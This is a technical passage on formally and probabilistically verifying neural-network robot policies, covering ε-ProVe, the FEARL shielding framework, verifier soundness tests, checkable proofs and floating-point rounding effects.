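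With 99.99 per cent confidence, at most 0.5 per cent of each box that ε-ProVe marks safe is unsafe. A deterministic verifier returns UNSAT only if no part of the box is unsafe. Marzari and colleagues ran an exact counter on 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had marked safe and found violations in two of them, covering 0.03 and 0.05 per cent of those boxes. Both figures are well within the permitted 0.5 per cent, but a deterministic verifier would have returned SAT for both boxes.

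Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) point out in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* that the statement also puts no limit on how bad the missed violations are. The unsafe 0.5 per cent could include a command to drive into a wall at full speed. They derive additional limits from extreme value theory, the statistics of largest and smallest values. They also sample to estimate the neurons' ranges and use these in a verifier based on linear bounds, which then gives its verdict with a stated confidence, such as 99 per cent.

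ε-ProVe also guarantees finding a minimum share of the safe space. For a network with d inputs, this share is ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ, where k measures how wide the safe regions are in units of ε. With k = 10, it is 64 per cent for two inputs but only 0.7 per cent for 22. In practice the method did far better. On one robot navigation network with 22 inputs, it found 64.7 per cent of the space safe, close to the 67.6 per cent estimated from a million random samples. A later method, RF-ProVe, uses randomised decision trees to propose the boxes and then refines them with more samples. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) gives statistical guarantees for the purity of RF-ProVe's boxes and for the share of the safe space they cover.

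### Switching the shield off where it isn't needed

Once the engineer has a map of safe boxes, the robot can turn off its shield inside them. Corsi, Amir and colleagues developed this method in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) because their shield was slow. It used a logic solver with 1,000 encoded formulas to check every action and find replacements for unsafe ones.

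Their main test was Particle World, a simulated arena where an agent measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in four directions and moves in one of them at each step. The agent must never move further than the distance it measures in that direction. They trained more than 250 policies and took the best five. None collided in 100 trials, but all had counterexamples to this rule, and in further runs they collided at rates of 0.21 to 0.62 per cent. A shield that checked every action prevented all the collisions. It replaced only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions but increased the computing time by a factor of 31 to 40.

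To reduce the computing time, Corsi and colleagues first used ε-ProVe to propose safe boxes, which took 4 to 8 minutes per policy. They then checked each proposed box with Marabou, which took 1.4 to 2.3 hours, and moved any box with a counterexample to the unsafe set. That set contained about 60,000 boxes on average, too many for the robot to search quickly, so they merged neighbouring boxes into larger ones. The larger boxes can include some safe inputs, which makes the shield run more often than necessary. With the merged boxes, the shield was active for 29 to 45 per cent of the time, and the computing time fell to between 13 and 22 times that of the unshielded policy.

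Marabou's check turns a statistical claim about each safe box into a deterministic one. But Corsi and colleagues typically used a slack margin, as in the Turtlebot study, so in a certified box, where no shield would intervene, the network could still choose a forbidden action that scores only slightly higher than the alternatives.

To save time, they also skipped Marabou in their second test, which used a robot with seven lidar beams, so the guarantee was only the statistical one. The shield was active between 1.3 and 61.7 per cent of the time, depending on the policy. They acknowledge that even if this robot obeys every rule, it could still hit an obstacle that fits between two beams.

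In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) use the unsafe boxes instead. They record the sensor readings that led to collisions in training, run ε-ProVe around each of them, and build a barrier function that keeps the robot away from the unsafe boxes and from obstacles it detects. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's speeds whenever they would break the barrier condition. The researchers report no safety violations with a Turtlebot and a water-monitoring drone. But their safe set is everything outside the boxes found unsafe, so it still contains any violations the sampling missed.

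### FEARL: a small safety module behind a large model

The policies in these studies are too small to interpret a camera image or a written instruction. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents FEARL, a framework meant to combine these abilities with verification by splitting the policy in two. A large *controller* reads the image and the instruction and condenses them into a *context vector* z, a list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small *safety module* with two layers of 32 units receives z together with readings s from dedicated safety sensors, such as lidar distances, and chooses the action.

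The verifier examines only the safety module. A typical property has this form:

For every s in the region R and every z with all entries between −1 and 1, the module does not choose a forbidden action.

Because the property covers every possible z, it doesn't matter how the controller works. If the controller mistakes a wall for a doorway, it still outputs a vector within the limits, which a proof would cover. However, the module has to be safe even for vectors that the controller never produces, and each entry of z adds an input to the query.

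Corsi and colleagues tested FEARL on three simulated tasks. In Playground, an agent moves around a flat arena and must avoid the edges. In the indoor task, a wheeled Hello Robot Stretch 2 drives to a goal named in a written instruction while avoiding obstacles. They built two controllers for this task, a custom one and one based on SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model (a network that turns images and instructions into robot actions). In the outdoor task, a four-legged Unitree GO2 must stay inside a square area 16 metres wide. The table shows what ε-ProVe certified with the same settings, 3,500 samples and 0.5 per cent.

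| Task | Safety readings | Context entries | Certified volume | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 2 | 64 | 99.4% | 23 seconds |
| Indoor, custom controller | 11 | 12 | 78.9% | 25 minutes |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 11 | 16 | 91.2% | 45 minutes |
| Outdoor | 3 | 128 | 82.7% | 55 minutes |

These percentages are hard to interpret because the rules apply to only part of the input space. The outdoor rules cover 25 per cent of it, since they apply only within 2 metres of the boundary and at certain headings, and the Playground rules cover 36 per cent. A module that broke every outdoor rule wherever it applied would still be safe in the other 75 per cent of the space, so 82.7 per cent may be a much weaker result than it looks.

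Each indoor rule applies when two or three neighbouring lidar beams all read 0.2 metres or less, out of a range of 3 metres. The five rules together cover less than 1 per cent of the input space, so any module would be safe in more than 99 per cent of it. The reported 78.9 per cent must therefore either refer only to the regions where a rule applies, or leave out a lot of space that ε-ProVe couldn't settle within its limit of 20 successive splits. Corsi and colleagues describe the figure only as a share of the input domain.

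With the shield active outside the certified boxes, none of the simulated policies violated a rule:

| Task | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 0% | 1.13% |
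| Outdoor | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0% | 0.74% |

The SmolVLA policy lost about one success in seven, though Corsi and colleagues call the losses in performance small. SmolVLA had a larger certified volume than the custom policy, yet the shield replaced its actions nine times as often, so certified volume is evidently a poor guide to how much a shield will interfere. One possible reason for the lost successes is that the shield turns the robot away from an obstacle and the policy immediately turns it back, until the episode runs out of time.

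### Gaps in the indoor rules

A shield can only enforce the rules it has, and the indoor rules have gaps. The 11 beams are 18 degrees apart, and the rule for an obstacle straight ahead applies only if the three middle beams all read 0.2 metres or less. At a distance of 0.15 metres, anything less than about 10 centimetres wide fits between the outer two of these, so no rule stops the robot from driving into a chair leg. The Turtlebot rules covered chair legs but missed most flat walls.

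A flat wall can cause a different problem by leaving the shield with no permitted action. If the robot faces a wall from 0.16 metres or closer, the two beams at 18 and 36 degrees on each side all read 0.2 metres or less. The rule for the left side then forbids both turning left and driving forward, the rule for the right side forbids both turning right and driving forward, and the robot has no other actions. Unless its body hits the wall first, the robot can get this close under the rules, because they still permit a forward step of 6 centimetres at 0.2 metres from the wall. Corsi and colleagues don't explain what the shield does then. An engineer could rule out this situation by checking beforehand that every reading has at least one permitted action, and that this action leads to a state where the same is true.

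### Volume and visits

The statistical certificate has a weakness of its own. Up to 0.5 per cent of the certified volume may be unsafe, and the shield is off there. How often this leads to a violation depends on where the robot spends its time. Corsi and colleagues prove that the share of steps with a violation is at most:

ρ × D × V

Here ρ is the permitted unsafe share, V is the certified volume and D is the peak visit density. D is how often the robot visits the most visited part of the input space, relative to how often it would if its visits were spread evenly.

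If visits are perfectly even, D is 1 and the bound for the custom indoor controller is 0.005 × 0.789, or about 0.4 per cent of steps. The bound rises to 39 per cent when D is 100. When D is above about 253, the bound exceeds 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing.

A density of 100 is easy to reach with many inputs. The custom indoor module has 23, and a robot that used 82 per cent of the range of each one, evenly and independently, would be confined to a hundredth of the space. The states a robot actually visits are much more concentrated. In a room where nothing moves, the robot's position and heading determine all 11 lidar readings, so every possible set of readings lies on a three-dimensional surface in an 11-dimensional space. This surface has zero volume, so the peak density is infinite, and the permitted 0.5 per cent could in principle contain every state that the robot visits.

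This doesn't mean violations are likely. For one to occur, the samples would have to miss places where the robot drives, and the simulations showed no sign of that. But the evidence for safety comes from the simulations, which cover only the cases that were tried.

A similar bound limits the reward that the robot loses because of the shield, and Corsi and colleagues cite it to explain why the losses were small. The bound is the product of the episode length, the peak density, the uncertified volume and the maximum reward. For the custom indoor controller, it is about 105 times the maximum reward (500 × 1 × 0.211), even if visits are spread evenly. No episode could lose that much, so the bound can't explain the small losses.

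Checking the boxes with a deterministic verifier, as in the 2024 study, would solve the main problem. If Marabou returned UNSAT for every certified box, with no slack margin, ρ would be zero and the visit density would no longer matter. Corsi, Kim and Fox report no such check for FEARL. Judging by Particle World, the check would probably take hours, but it would only need to be done once, before deployment.

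An even simpler option is to leave the shield on. The indoor rules compare 11 distances with a threshold, which takes far less than a millisecond. Searching a list of boxes with 23 sides could easily take longer. Switching the shield off made sense with the slow solver in 2024, but for rules this simple, certification is more useful for estimating in advance where the shield might need to intervene.

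### Eighteen episodes on a real robot

Corsi and colleagues also ran FEARL on a physical Stretch 2 in an area of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres. This version of the policy navigated without an overhead image of the room, and ε-ProVe certified 77.1 per cent of its input space. With the shield, the robot reached its goal in 61.1 per cent of 18 episodes and never collided. Without the shield, it succeeded equally often but collided in 27.8 per cent of episodes (five of 18).

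The shield probably prevented collisions. If it had made no difference, all five collisions would have fallen in the unshielded group only about 2 per cent of the time. However, the trial is too small to show that collisions are rare with the shield. A robot that collides in 15 per cent of episodes has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 18 without a collision, so the true rate with the shield could plausibly be that high.

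The certificate for this policy also rests on weaker numbers than the ones in simulation. To save time, Corsi and colleagues reduced the samples per box from 3,500 to 100, and they state an unsafe share of 0.5 per cent with 97.6 per cent confidence. The sampling theorem doesn't support this combination. For a single box it gives:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

The confidence is therefore 39 per cent for one box, and lower for several boxes together. Reaching 97.6 per cent for one box would take about 745 samples. With 100 samples, we can be 97.6 per cent confident only that the unsafe share is at most 3.7 per cent.

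Combining the samples from many boxes doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because ε-ProVe keeps the boxes that pass and tests the others again in smaller pieces. If violations made up 1 per cent of the space and were spread evenly through it, a box tested with 100 samples would pass with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. After five rounds, ε-ProVe would have marked about 90 per cent of the space safe, and that part would contain twice the permitted share of violations. With 3,500 samples per box, almost no boxes would pass.

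The stated confidence for the simulations is more plausible. It holds only if no more than about 4,160 boxes were tested, and the study doesn't report the number. Even if one run tested all of the roughly 2.1 million boxes that 20 successive splits can produce, the confidence would still be around 95 per cent.

On the real robot, the shield also depends on how the software processes the lidar data. The lidar produces about ten scans per second, and the software averages each distance over the last three to five. If someone steps in front of the robot, the older scans still show open space, so the average stays above 0.2 metres until nearly all the averaged scans show the person. At full speed, the robot could travel roughly 10 centimetres in that time. If a beam returns no valid reading, the software records the maximum distance of 3 metres. A surface that reflects the beam away would then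 look like open space, as it did to the F1/10 racing car. The safety module and the shield can't correct either error because they receive the distances only after this processing.

### Guaranteed ranges for a probability

Certified volume treats all inputs as equally likely. If an engineer knows how the inputs are distributed, a verifier can weight each box by its probability instead. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, do this for inputs with Gaussian noise, the bell-shaped distribution that engineers often use for sensor errors. They add up the boxes that are proved safe and those that are proved unsafe:

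- The probability of safety is at least the total probability of the safe boxes.
- It is at most 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes.

In the two-neuron example, if every input in the region were equally likely, the four rows of the table would give a range from 75 to 93.75 per cent, which contains the true value of 84.5 per cent. Splitting the mixed boxes further would narrow the range.

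Li and colleagues also use random samples, but only to decide where to split the input space. Samples near the border between safe and unsafe inputs train a regression tree, which divides the space into boxes, and the method then tries to prove each box safe or unsafe using CROWN's linear bounds. It always continues with the undecided box with the highest probability. An unlucky sample can slow the method but can't make the range wrong, whereas in ε-ProVe it can cause a box to be labeled safe when it isn't. In tests that included ACAS Xu and a rocket-landing controller, the method was up to ten times faster than basic branch and bound. *BaB-prob* (2025) also applies branch and bound to probabilistic verification, but splits on the inputs to neurons.

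The range is only as reliable as the distribution used to compute it. A Gaussian may describe a lidar beam's error at one position quite well, and the result is then the probability of a safe decision at that position. The probability of a safe drive also depends on which positions the robot reaches, and a shield changes those positions whenever it replaces an action. If an engineer estimates the distribution from unshielded drives, the range could therefore be valid for the robot without the shield but not with it.

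## Errors in verifiers and differences in deployed networks

The verifiers that produced the proofs in the earlier case studies may have bugs, and a robot's processor may compute slightly different outputs from those of the network that was verified. Verifier bugs are easier to study because researchers can test for them without a robot.

### When no tool finds a violation

The yearly verifier contest mostly relies on counterexamples from other tools to expose a tool's false UNSAT result. This check fails when a violation exists but no tool can find it.

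In the 2023 contest, Marabou returned UNSAT for every query in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network with more complicated operations than ReLU. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the benchmark's designers had made it harder by removing most of the queries for which an attack could find a counterexample. No tool found a violation that would have contradicted Marabou. Zhou and colleagues report that Marabou's perfect score later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how it used an external solver.

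Two tools can also agree on a wrong answer because they share code. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both compute their bounds with the auto_LiRPA software package, so a bug in it can affect both.

### Planted violations

SoundnessBench's 26 networks contain 206 planted violations, so it doesn't rely on agreement between tools. Zhou and colleagues trained each network to give the wrong label at the planted inputs and the right label at every input that an attack had recently found. They aimed for the wrong label to score only about 0.01 higher than the right one, because larger margins made the violations easier for attacks to find. For the final filtering, they used attacks with up to 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each.

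The remaining violations occupy very little space. In one network, the input region extends 0.5 in each direction, but the planted inputs are on average only 0.00026 from an input with the correct label.

Any UNSAT answer on these queries is a false proof. The table gives the number of false proofs for each network type on which at least one verifier failed. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT can split either neurons or inputs, and Zhou and colleagues tested both settings.

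| Verifier | Network type | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | Average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | Average pooling | 7 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | Average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | Average pooling | 4 of 20 |
| Marabou 2023 | Tanh | 10 of 18 |
| Marabou 2023 | Vision transformer | 19 of 20 |

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in the auto_LiRPA package. An average-pooling layer slides a small window across an image and outputs the average of the pixels inside it. The package computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. When a network used a different step, the bounds were wrong and the package gave no warning. Its developers fixed the bug using test cases from SoundnessBench, and both verifiers adopted the fix.

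Nobody has found the cause of Marabou's errors, though its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. The 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs on the tanh networks, but it doesn't support vision transformers. PyRAT gave no false proofs at all, but it doesn't support vision transformers either.

Most robot policies in the earlier sections are fully connected ReLU networks. SoundnessBench has 31 planted violations in networks of this kind and 106 in ReLU networks with convolutional layers, and no verifier gave a false proof for any of them. This is reassuring, but a verifier that times out can't give a false proof. Marabou 2023 proved only 7.5 per cent of the ordinary queries on the simplest convolutional networks, so its lack of false proofs there is only weak evidence that it is sound.

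### Penalties for wrong answers

The contest deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one, so a tool gains from guessing UNSAT only if it is right more than 93.75 per cent of the time. In 2025, the sampling tool SobolBox returned 55 incorrect results, NeuralSAT returned five, CORA returned two and α,β-CROWN returned none. These counts include SAT answers given without a valid counterexample.

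The contest also added a version of SoundnessBench to its main track. Every query in this version has a planted violation. Developers know this from the published description, so they know that UNSAT is always wrong there and could avoid the penalty by returning "unknown". The original set includes queries without planted violations to prevent this.

An error can be penalized only if somebody detects it. A robotics engineer with a new policy has no planted violations to compare the verifier's answers with, and needs evidence that a particular UNSAT answer is correct.

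### Proofs that another program can check

Some verifiers can record a proof of each UNSAT answer for a separate, much simpler program to check. Isac and colleagues introduced the first method for verifiers that combine linear programming with case splits, in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes what the verifier records:

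- a tree that copies the case splits made during the search
- a list of numbers for each final case, showing that its equations have no solution
- any tighter bounds that the verifier derived along the way, with a justification for each

The two-neuron policy from the section on verification engines shows how the numbers work. The policy is unsafe if its turning margin m is zero or less, for an obstacle distance d from 0 to 0.2 and a target bearing b from −1 to 1. The verifier splits on the sign of b + d. If b + d is at least zero, the first neuron is active and these equations hold:

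- (1) m − h2 + h1 − 0.5 = 0, which defines the margin
- (2) h1 − b − d = 0, because the first neuron is active
- (3) h2 − b + d − s = 0 with s ≥ 0, because ReLU never outputs less than its input

For this case the verifier records the weights 1, −1 and 1. The checker multiplies each equation by its weight and adds them up:

m − 0.5 + 2d − s = 0

A violation requires m ≤ 0, and d is at most 0.2, so the left-hand side is at most 0 − 0.5 + 0.4 − 0 = −0.1. It can't equal zero, so this case contains no violation.

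If b + d is zero or less, h1 is zero. Equation (1) alone, with weight 1, gives m − h2 − 0.5 = 0, but the left-hand side is at most −0.5, so this case contains no violation either. The two cases cover every input, which completes the proof.

In general, the checker receives equations Ax = 0 with limits l ≤ x ≤ u, and a list of weights w. Constants such as 0.5 fit this form if they multiply a variable fixed at 1. The case is impossible if:

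wᵀAx < 0 for every x between l and u

A version of Farkas's lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable weights exist whenever a case has no solution. *PICID* (2025) points out that the verifier can construct these weights while it solves the linear program.

Wrong weights can't lead the checker to accept a false proof. If the verifier recorded the weights 1, −1 and 0 in the first case above, the combined left-hand side would be m − h2 − 0.5 + b + d, which can be as high as 0.7. The checker would reject the proof because the range of this expression includes zero.

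### The cost of a proof

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a checker that takes little time to check one case. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of nonzero entries in the matrix A and the length of the numbers. It uses exact fractions, so rounding can't affect its verdict. The paper gives a worked example but no performance test.

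The Turtlebot policy has 483 weights and biases, which gives roughly 600 nonzero entries. If an exact operation takes a microsecond, checking a proof with a million cases would take about ten minutes. Each case requires about 67 recorded numbers, so the proof would be about half a gigabyte. Harder queries could require far more cases, which is why *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies ways to shrink these proofs.

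Recording proofs can also shorten the verifier's search. If the proof of a contradiction gives zero weight to every equation that depends on a neuron's state, the verifier didn't need to split on that neuron to reach it. It can then skip other parts of the search that contain the same contradiction. *PICID* uses proofs to learn from contradictions in this way.

Numerical errors can invalidate a proof even when the verifier's answer is right. Isac and colleagues describe UNSAT queries for which the verifier produced a flawed proof. A rejected proof therefore shows that the evidence is faulty, but the property may still be true. Isac and colleagues suggest passing the affected case to another proof-producing solver and inserting its result into the proof tree.

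Coverage is a bigger limitation than checking time. Zhou and colleagues note that proof production works only with the verifier it was built for, so it can't test most other tools. But the range of verifiers covered is growing. Kaulen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by NeuralSAT's developers on generating and checking proofs.

### Trust in the checker

A bug in a checker could make it accept a false proof. Isac and colleagues argued that theirs was simple enough to trust, since it mostly traverses a tree and adds up equations. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) implements the checker in Imandra, a language that also supports mathematical proofs about programs, and proves that whenever the checker's core accepts the numbers for a case, the corresponding query has no solution.

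Even a correct checker examines only the equations it receives. If the software that turns a network file into equations misreads a pooling layer, as auto_LiRPA did, the proof may be valid but describe the wrong network. The checker would catch this mistake only if it built the equations itself from the original file.

*TorchLean* (2026) reduces this risk by defining the network once in Lean, a proof assistant, and using that definition both to run the network and to verify it. Outside solvers can supply proofs, which Lean then checks against the same definition. If the engineer converts the network to other code for the robot, that conversion needs its own evidence.

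A checker would have been most useful at the end of the Turtlebot study, when two policies remained. With six properties per policy, an engineer would have needed to check at most 12 UNSAT answers to rule out a verifier bug in the final selection.

### Rounding and the order of additions

A correct proof about a network's equations may still not apply to the code on the robot, because computers round. Double precision, a common 64-bit number format, can represent 2^53 and 2^53 + 2 but not the whole number between them. Adding 1 to 2^53 therefore gives 2^53 again under the usual rounding rule, and the result depends on the order of the operations:

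- 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 = 0
- 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 = 1

In single precision, the 32-bit format that most machine-learning software uses by default, the same thing happens at 2^24, or about 16.8 million.

Ordinary networks rarely contain such large numbers, but smaller rounding errors can also break a property. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(1 + |x|). On real numbers, its output never falls as x rises, but in single precision it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

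Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the final range is certain to contain the exact real-valued output. Szász and colleagues proved in 2025 that this range may still miss the output a device computes.

The sum above shows how this happens. A verifier that calculates 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gets the range [1, 1], because every step is exact. If the robot adds the same numbers as 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, it gets 0, outside that range. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because it would also give 1.

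If the verifier follows the robot's order instead, it rounds 2^53 + 1 in both directions, which gives [2^53, 2^53 + 2]. Subtracting 2^53 leaves [0, 2], which contains both the exact sum and the robot's result. Szász and colleagues proved more generally that interval bounds are sound for a device's computed output if the device always performs the operations in the same order and the bounds follow that order and the device's precision and rounding rule.

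On many systems the engineer doesn't know the order in which numbers are added. It can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once, and parallel hardware may change it between runs. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that gives the smallest or largest result is NP-hard, and they show that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find the smallest result. They also tested verifiers on networks designed to behave differently in different computing environments, and every verifier missed unsafe behaviour that could occur after deployment.

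Ordinary policies are unlikely to change so drastically, but small differences do occur unintentionally. In the 2025 contest, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer and satisfied it on another. They therefore also scored the results with a tolerance of one millionth, accepting counterexamples that narrowly missed a violation. Excluding SobolBox, this raised the number of incorrect results from 7 to 58. Some of the extra 51 may be correct proofs about the real-valued network, with margins so narrow that rounding can eliminate them.

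### A margin larger than the rounding error

One remedy is to prove the property with a margin. The engineer calculates how far rounding can move the network's outputs and requires the safe action's score to be better than every other action's by more than that.

Rounding in single precision changes the result of each addition or multiplication by at most a fraction u = 2^−24, or about 0.00000006. When a neuron adds up n products and a bias, each term goes through at most n + 1 roundings, whatever the order of the additions. The error is therefore at most about (n + 1)u times the sum of the terms' absolute values.

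For a policy the size of the Turtlebot's, suppose that all inputs lie between 0 and 1, and that the absolute values of each neuron's weights and bias add up to at most 10. The errors then build up as follows:

| Layer | Largest sum of absolute values | New rounding error | Error carried over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden (9 inputs) | 10 | 100u | 0 | 100u |
| Second hidden (16 inputs) | 100 | 1,700u | 1,000u | 2,700u |
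| Output (16 inputs) | 1,000 | 17,000u | 27,000u | 44,000u |

ReLU never enlarges an error, so it adds nothing to the total. Each score can be off by at most 44,000u, or about 0.0026, and the difference between two scores by at most 0.0053. The output condition for a violation becomes:

y_forward ≥ y_left − 0.0053 and y_forward ≥ y_right − 0.0053

An UNSAT result now means that, for every input in the region, the output for at least one turn exceeds the output for forward by more than 0.0053, so rounding can't make forward the highest output. The slack margins in the Turtlebot queries had the opposite effect.

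This approach works with an ordinary verifier, whatever the order of additions, but a safe policy may fail the stricter query. A margin of 0.0053 could matter for the DDQN policies in the Turtlebot study, since about three quarters of their ordinary decisions had leads below 0.042. In double precision, the same calculation gives a margin of about 10^−11, which would almost never matter.

The margin covers only the network's own arithmetic. If the verifier doesn't round its bounds safely, the engineer also has to allow for the verifier's rounding errors. The code that scales the sensor readings also rounds, so the input region should extend slightly beyond its intended limits. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) applies a related idea to robustness proofs, using limits on how quickly a network's output can change.

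### Fixed-point arithmetic

Fixed-point code stores every number as a whole number of small steps. Adding whole numbers is exact unless the total is too large for the format, so the order of the additions doesn't change the result. The code rounds only when it rescales the result of a multiplication, and the error is at most half a step if it rounds to the nearest step. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as a possible way to get proofs that hold on the device.

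With a step of 1/65,536 and the same assumptions about the weights, each neuron can add up its products exactly and round once. The error is then at most 0.5 steps after the first layer, 10 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 5.5 steps after the second and 10 × 5.5 + 0.5 = 55.5 steps at the output. The output bound is about 0.0008, less than a third of the single-precision bound. The numbers in this example never exceed 1,000, so 32 bits are enough to store them and 64 bits are enough for the intermediate sums.

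Rounding a network's weights creates a slightly different network, so the engineer has to verify the rounded version. Coarse rounding can also make the policy perform worse. The 2025 contest included an extreme case, a traffic-sign network whose weights are all −1 or 1. It recognised 81.5 per cent of German signs, compared with 96.5 per cent for a larger network that also has some real-valued parameters. The smaller network also received smaller images, so its weights may explain only part of the gap.

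### Verifying the program itself

The most direct remedy is to verify the robot's code instead of the network's equations. General software verifiers can analyse C programs, including how they round numbers. They could in principle also find errors in the surrounding code, which can be just as serious. Manino and colleagues mention a type-conversion error that led to the loss of a 370-million-dollar rocket.

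Researchers tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single functions to whole neural networks, for which they had established the right answers as far as possible. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11 per cent of the programs and an incorrect one for 3 per cent, and reached no conclusion on the rest.

| Code | Programs | Correct | Incorrect |
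|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Small artificial networks | 380 | 8% | 2% |
| Networks for control tasks | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Networks for predicting motion, including a ground robot's | 35 | 0% | 0% |

Results differed widely between tools, which the averages don't show. CBMC gave 371 correct answers, including all 80 on the control networks, but also reported 121 violations that don't exist. PeSCo was more dangerous because it gave ten false proofs. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones.

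An earlier version of ESBMC gave 295 wrong answers on the same programs, mostly because of a bug that the tool's developers found through the first release of this benchmark. The 2025 version gave 231 correct answers and ten wrong ones, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and no wrong ones.

A policy like the Turtlebot's is close to the limit of what ESBMC could handle. On one set of artificial ReLU networks, it solved every query for networks with five inputs and up to 322 parameters, but none for networks with 13 or more inputs, the smallest of which had 626 parameters. The Turtlebot policy has 483 parameters, nine inputs and an extra hidden layer.

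Manino and colleagues also measured how often translation into C changes an answer. They took 208 queries for which ordinary network verifiers had found counterexamples and ran those counterexamples on the C code. For two queries, one of which concerned the ground robot, none of the counterexamples still violated the property. They couldn't test the UNSAT answers in the same way, because a proof doesn't provide an input to run.

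### Choosing a remedy for a small policy

For a small ReLU policy on a robot's processor, an output margin is probably the best choice. The engineer can calculate it from the actual weights, add it to the existing queries and run the policy in double precision if the margin is too large. ReLU also makes the calculation simple because it only compares a number with zero, while tanh usually depends on a math library whose rounding can differ between systems.

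Running the policy as plain C code on a single core would make its behaviour easier to reproduce. Tools such as onnx2c, which Manino and colleagues used, generate this code from a network file. Fixed-point arithmetic makes most sense on a processor without floating-point hardware. Software verifiers are better suited to short pieces of code around the network, such as the conversion of sensor readings or the choice between tied actions.

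The robot studies described so far made little use of these remedies. The Turtlebot study used margins, but they loosened the safety rule instead of tightening it. Manino and colleagues came closest to testing program verification, but none of the eight tools they tried settled any query about the ground robot's network.
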